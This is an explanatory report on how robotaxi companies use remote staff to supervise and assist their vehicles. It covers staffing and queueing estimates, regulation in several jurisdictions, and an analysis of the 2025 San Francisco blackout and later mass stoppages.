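Tesla's remote staff may drive a vehicle only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. They can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, according to Tesla's letter to Markey.

Like Waymo's agents, these staff respond to a queue of requests, which can come from the software or from a passenger. They cannot connect to a vehicle unless Tesla's system assigns it to them. Tesla told Markey that they work in Austin and Palo Alto but did not say how many there are, so a staffing ratio cannot be calculated.

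For part of 2026, Tesla also had people following its robotaxis. In January, Elon Musk announced that robotaxis in Austin were driving without safety monitors in the car. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that the monitors had moved to separate cars that followed the robotaxis. This is still constant supervision, so it saves no labour compared with a monitor in the passenger seat, and it needs an extra vehicle.

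Bonk (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August, all the Austin rides that outside observers tracked, across 54 vehicles, had no monitor inside. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that on 3 September, Tesla announced its robotaxis had driven more than a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo's fleet drove a million miles in under two days in February. "Unsupervised" here means without a monitor in the vehicle, so Tesla's total could include miles driven with a staffed car following behind.

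Texas had 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo vehicles on its register on 11 November, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). A registered vehicle may not be in service, and the register does not record whether a monitor is on board. Of the Tesla vehicles, 573 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so a person inside could not take over as an ordinary safety driver would. Tesla will therefore depend more on its software and remote staff as it adds Cybercabs.

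### Why companies keep the rate secret

Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None gave either figure. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets, and Waymo added that competitors could use its rate to tell how quickly its engineering was improving. Nuro said that detailed answers could compromise security and privacy. May Mobility argued that its rate changed too fast for past figures to be a guide. Aurora said only that the frequency varied, and offered Markey's staff a private briefing on matters it considered proprietary.

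Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, believes companies have another motive for keeping quiet. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes her as saying they do so "because then it would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey similarly argues that vehicles that often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even when nobody steers them remotely.

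Secrecy is weak evidence for this view, because a company with excellent software might also hide its progress from rivals. Waymo mainly replies that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because its vehicles resolve most questions before an agent answers and sometimes ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed. Cruise's experience supports this, since its vehicles averaged a session every few miles but many of those sessions needed no human input.

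But an answer to Markey's second question would have addressed this problem by distinguishing a vehicle that sent 100 requests and followed a human's new plan once from one that needed a new plan 50 times. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could presumably provide much more detail than it does.

Waymo also points to its safety record. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The crash rate matters more to passengers than how often the vehicle sent a request for help. But remote agents were available throughout those miles, so the record reflects both the software and the agents. It doesn't show how safe the vehicles would be with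 fewer agents per vehicle, as Waymo expects to have as it grows.

Waymo told Markey that it expected its requests per mile to keep falling. A rise in vehicles per agent would not be enough to confirm this, because larger teams are more efficient even when each vehicle needs just as much help. If 50 of Waymo's 70 agents were busy on average in February, then by Erlang's square-root rule, a fleet of 20,000 vehicles with the same needs per vehicle would require about 385 agents. That would be one agent for every 52 vehicles instead of 43, without any improvement in the software.

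A company could settle most of the dispute by publishing four numbers: requests per thousand miles, the share of requests that a person answers, the share of answers that change the vehicle's plan, and the mean handling time. Outsiders could then calculate how much human time the fleet uses and track its progress. Competitors could judge the software's performance from these numbers, but they would not learn how it works.

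### How these fleets differ from the merging model

Staffing figures from working fleets cannot confirm Hickert and colleagues' estimates for highway merging, even where the ratios look similar, because the remote staff do different work. In the earlier merging example, 11 supervisors cover about 300 AVs, or 27 each, close to the 23 moving vehicles per Waymo agent. But the supervisors in that example take control of vehicles at speed, whereas Waymo's agents only advise and Tesla's remote staff drive too slowly for a highway merge.

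Most requests from robotaxis can also wait, which lets the same team do more work. Erlang's formulas give the difference for a team of 70 people handling 30-second calls. If 99.9 percent of merging AVs must get a supervisor immediately, only about 49 people can be busy on average. If vehicles can wait, and 99 percent must get an answer within 30 seconds, about 66 can be busy. The team can therefore handle about a third more work, but with so few people free, a small rise in demand would produce long queues.

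A robotaxi company can also reduce demand for remote help before a queue forms. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves sessions to another centre. Under the merging model, a company could stop sending AVs onto the highway when its supervisors were busy, but that would not help those already on the ramp.

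The model is also about highways, while robotaxis work mainly on city streets. Waymo was the exception until November 2026, when it stopped carrying passengers on freeways after California's ban. It has continued to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo has therefore gone back, at least for now, to constant supervision on the type of road for which Hickert and colleagues designed their method.

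### Rules in California

Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, according to Hubbard, well over half of its total. New rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took effect in stages from April 2026. They cover licensing, permits and training for remote staff, as the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) outlines.

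California's April 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles require companies to train and certify both remote drivers and remote assistants for their tasks. Remote drivers must have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but other remote drivers have no such limit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

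The DMV told the committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for this work. This allows Waymo to keep using its staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents and hold Philippine licences. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules. Agents working in the US can also make serious mistakes, since it was an agent in Michigan who gave the wrong answer in the Austin school bus case.

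California regulates response times rather than the number of vehicles per person. Since July 2026, remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. This is probably better than a fixed ratio, because one person for every 40 vehicles may be plenty in a large fleet that rarely needs help but too few in a small fleet that needs it often. However, the limit applies to calls from officials, so a company could meet it while its vehicles waited much longer for advice.

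The new rules also replace yearly disengagement reports, which covered only test fleets. Companies must now report "immobilizations" in both testing and commercial service. An immobilization occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Each report includes how long the vehicle was stopped and what the company tried first.

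These reports will give a much better picture of the worst failures, but they leave out most human help. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for five minutes and an agent then gets it moving by suggesting a path, the stop does not meet the definition because nobody retrieved or drove the vehicle. The same stop would count if a Tesla employee drove the vehicle away remotely. The reports could therefore make a company that relies on advice look better than one that relies on remote driving, even if their vehicles get stuck equally often.

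### Federal rules and proposals

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, but some companies have individual obligations. Zoox, for example, operates under an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that explicitly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and said in spring 2026 that he was working on a bill to impose strict rules on companies' use of remote operators, according to Blasting News' *Veicoli autonomi, Markey denuncia 'grave mancanza di trasparenza'* (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a related bill on how robotaxis should respond to emergency crews and on the reporting of unexpected stops, according to Maxwell's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026).

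A bipartisan House draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of AV crashes and require quarterly reports of miles driven in commercial service. It would also override many state restrictions, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Crash and mileage data would make it easier to compare companies' safety, but would not show how much human help their vehicles received. Depending on its final wording, the act could weaken state rules such as California's.

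### Rules in China and Europe

China's Ministry of Transport issued safety guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis in designated areas to use remote safety officers, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Compared with constant supervision by one person per vehicle, this saves at most two thirds of the labour, however good the software is. The Chinese operator Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year. Either some cities allow far fewer staff than the guidelines require, or the two figures count people with different duties.

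European rules focus on what remote staff may do and who may do it. EU regulation 2022/1426 does not let a remote intervention operator drive. Germany requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off. The supervisor normally needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, which may be why Schrank and colleagues tested their workplace on people with engineering degrees. Since December 2025, Germany has also allowed remote driving under separate trial rules.

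Strict qualifications could make remote staff more reliable, but they also make each worker more expensive and harder to replace. A company that can recruit only engineers has a stronger reason to reduce the number and length of interventions than one that can hire anyone with a driving licence. It may also find it harder to add staff when demand suddenly rises.

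## What happens when many vehicles ask for help at once?

The staffing formulas assume that vehicles call for help independently. If a city's robotaxis make 100 independent requests an hour on average, they will make 150 or more in an hour about once in 60 years, and 1,000 practically never. But when the power fails, every robotaxi that reaches a dark traffic light has the same reason to call. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

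### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, the car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, asked what had gone wrong. Waymo (2026) filed its answer on 30 January, and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's account two weeks later. The table combines both accounts.

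| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | The first traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power, and city dispatchers began phoning its emergency hotline |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections |
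| 5:28 PM | Staff phoned the hotline about a Waymo car blocking an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher phoned about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew, and was still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park its cars or call them back |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city received more reports of stopped AVs than at any other time that day |

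Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per vehicle. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

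SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county agency's summary of a later hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, not vehicles. It also reports at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted. Each lasted at least two minutes, so they added up to at least 53 hours, but the true total could be several times that. At first, Waymo would not disclose the number of stops either. CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) records Waymo's lawyer telling a judge on 9 January that the number was a trade secret, because a rival could combine it with a map of dark traffic signals to work out how Waymo uses its fleet. Waymo published the number three weeks later, but in March it still declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic.

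### The hotline and the emergency services

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, according to the city's filing. The city believes a large majority of that time was spent on hold, though it cannot document this in detail. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, most of it on hold. If that call was one of the 31, the others averaged about three and a half minutes. News reports counted all 53 minutes as hold time, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* slightly overstates the delay by reporting a 53-minute wait before anyone answered.

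The city identified 42 incidents involving AVs between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks it missed some incidents because its staff put their normal duties ahead of record-keeping. It also admits it cannot fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

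The two filings disagree on some points. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four such incidents. Waymo also dates the surge to 5 PM, but by then firefighters had moved one car and dispatchers had been calling the hotline for about two hours.

The blackout also left emergency crews with less time to deal with stopped cars. The city's 911 operators received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58 percent.

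### How a queue grows

A team with plenty of spare capacity can still fall behind quickly. Suppose a city's robotaxis normally make 100 requests an hour and each takes an agent 30 seconds. That is 50 minutes of work an hour, so a team of five is idle five sixths of the time, and fewer than one request in 500 has to wait.

During a blackout, requests rise tenfold to 1,000 an hour. Five agents can answer only 600, so the queue grows by 400 cars an hour.

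| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 400 | 40 minutes |

If requests return to normal after an hour, the team needs another 48 minutes to clear the queue. This may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. In a real fleet, the queue would grow more slowly as it got longer, because waiting cars do not send second requests, but that slowdown would mean that much of the fleet was standing still.

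A Waymo car that stops at an intersection while waiting for help can trap the Waymo cars behind it, and these may then need help too. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Each request also takes longer to resolve, because the agent has to find a way through a jam instead of confirming that an intersection is clear. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem.

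Both goals of scalable supervision, fewer and shorter interventions, therefore fail at the same time. If gridlock doubles the handling time to a minute, the five agents can answer only 300 requests an hour, and after an hour 700 cars are waiting instead of 400. If handling times stay that long, clearing the queue takes three and a half hours instead of 48 minutes.

Constant supervision avoids this weakness because every car has its own supervisor, so a shared problem cannot cause a shortage. Tesla told the commission that its Californian cars, which all had a driver at the wheel, kept running through the blackout. The drivers could have taken over if the software had performed poorly.

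### What went wrong?

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cellular links between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo's account points to the queue of help requests instead. Philip Koopman, an AV safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, had reached a similar conclusion within days, telling Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble.

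Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who has criticised companies' secrecy about remote help, thought the risk should have been obvious. In an analysis in Carrier Management (2025), she called for federal rules on remote operations that would require backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, since it had failed to handle a blackout.

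Waymo replied that the event was new to it. When the service was young, the company had designed its cars to lean towards asking for confirmation, and this had worked in smaller outages. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking should address. But in March, a Waymo representative conceded at a city hearing that the company "did not perform well".

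The hotline had already failed during another emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

It is also unclear whether the number of requests alone can explain the backlog. Suppose half of the 7,000 crossings happened between 5 PM and 5:55 PM, and each needed a 30-second confirmation. This would have kept about 32 agents busy. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later, although they served all its cities. Most of the agents may have been busy elsewhere, or the requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Smith suggests another possibility, that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage itself. Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritizing problems,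 but would not disclose its ratio of agents to vehicles.

### Letting cars go without asking

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which makes its cars more likely to treat a dark signal there as out of service and cross without asking for confirmation. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

This requires almost no labour, but it removes a check. If agents would have prevented one bad crossing in every 1,000, 7,000 crossings without confirmation would include seven bad ones. Skipping confirmation is probably worth the risk at dark signals, because the cars were usually right and a car standing in an intersection is also dangerous. It would be harder to justify for a school bus or a flooded road, where the software may be unsure for good reason.

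The remedy also works only for causes that Waymo has foreseen, while an alert based on waiting time would work whatever the cause. In the example above, 90 seconds after the surge begins, the wait for a new request passes one minute.

### Spare staff and help from other cities

The example city would need at least nine agents to keep up with 1,000 requests an hour, and on an ordinary day they would be busy 9 percent of the time. Keeping the extra agents on call at home would be cheaper, but if five more agents took 30 minutes to log in, they would find 200 cars waiting. The larger team would then need another hour to clear the backlog if the surge continued.

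Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the commission that no company could plausibly have enough remote operators for such an emergency. Waymo has since said it strengthened its "surge-staffing" but gave no numbers, according to Sega.

Sharing agents between cities is a much cheaper way to keep a reserve. If five cities like the one in the example shared 25 agents, a tenfold surge in one city would raise the total to 1,400 requests an hour, less than half of what the team could handle. Waymo's agents already work across cities, like the agent in Michigan who answered the car in Austin, so this reserve was presumably available during the blackout and was still too small. Sharing would help even less if a software fault or network failure affected every city at once.

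Remote agents also cannot replace the crews who go out to retrieve cars. Cummings puts the average time to resolve a blockage at about 20 minutes, according to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. At that rate, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars, even if they could drive straight from one to the next.

### Withdrawing the fleet early

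Waymo says it suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began. That was nearly six hours after the first signals went dark. In the example, stopping the surge after 15 minutes rather than an hour would cut the number of waiting cars from 400 to 100.

Suspending the service does not immediately stop the requests, because cars returning to a depot still have to cross intersections where the traffic lights are out. The depot may have no power either, so it is better for the cars to park nearby first. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, then brought them back in waves.

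Early withdrawal costs the company fares and leaves some people without transport, possibly when they need it most. A cautious company will also sometimes withdraw for an emergency that never develops. These drawbacks seem modest compared with a delayed ambulance, and Waymo now appears to accept them when it has a forecast, which it would not have for an earthquake. In late November 2026, it paused service across much of the Bay Area before a series of storms to help keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to NewsBreak's *Waymo pauses robotaxis for major storm*.

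### When stopping is the hazard

These remedies would matter less if a car that needed help could always wait where it would do no harm. A minimal risk condition is supposed to provide this, but Smith argues that the engineering standard SAE J3016 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the stop. He has pushed for such a minimum for four years.

How a vehicle behaves while it waits for advice affects how it should be classified. At level 4 of the standard, the software must reach a safe state without human help, while at level 3 it may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better description.

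Requiring cars to leave the lane first would also have drawbacks. The software would have to drive to the roadside without an operator's answer, and hundreds of cars would need somewhere to park at once. In gridlock, there may be no way to reach the roadside. A car should therefore look for a place to stop before it enters an intersection it may be unable to handle, even if that sometimes means a needless detour.

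### Later mass stoppages

On 1 April 2026, police in Wuhan, China, said that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the internet company Baidu. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who was told on screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that help was on its way, and then got out alone. Others were afraid to leave because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. If the driving system itself had failed, advice from remote assistants would probably not have moved the cars, however many assistants were free.

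San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July 2026, when crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen trapped cars, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports dozens. Some waited so long that their batteries ran out and they had to be towed, when an agent might have solved the original problem remotely. Mayor Daniel Lurie told the state in a letter that the stopped cars had blocked key streets and that shuttle buses were caught in the jam, KQED reported.

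Then, on 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city and several Waymo cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through the water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service at around 11 AM. Neither stoppage involved a blackout, so the new software for dark signals could not have prevented them.

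### What regulators have done since

San Francisco asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on the number, length and location of stoppages. According to EVwire, Lurie's letter went further, saying companies should have to prove through testing that their systems can handle unusually heavy traffic and demand, and show that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes.

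The commission's main proposal so far includes none of this. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft by the commissioner in charge, covers matters such as permit exemptions, airports and the disclosure of operating areas, but contains no requirements on mass stoppages or emergency plans. The commission could vote on it from 8 October. Meanwhile, in August, the commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, more than tripling its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*, 2026). Hatlestad (2026) complains in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the public still cannot see how long stoppages last, because Waymo marks that part of its regular reports as confidential.

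State lawmakers set a more specific rule in AB 1777. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it, according to the California Legislature. During the blackout, the city sent two such warnings about the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocked one of the crews.

Another bill, SB 1246, would give companies five minutes to move a car that is obstructing a lane or intersection if it can still drive, and 30 minutes if it needs a crew or a tow truck. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reported in August that the bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly. In the example of the five agents, the wait for a new request would exceed five minutes within eight minutes of the start of the surge. A company could meet such a limit only by having its cars clear the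 road without waiting for an agent.
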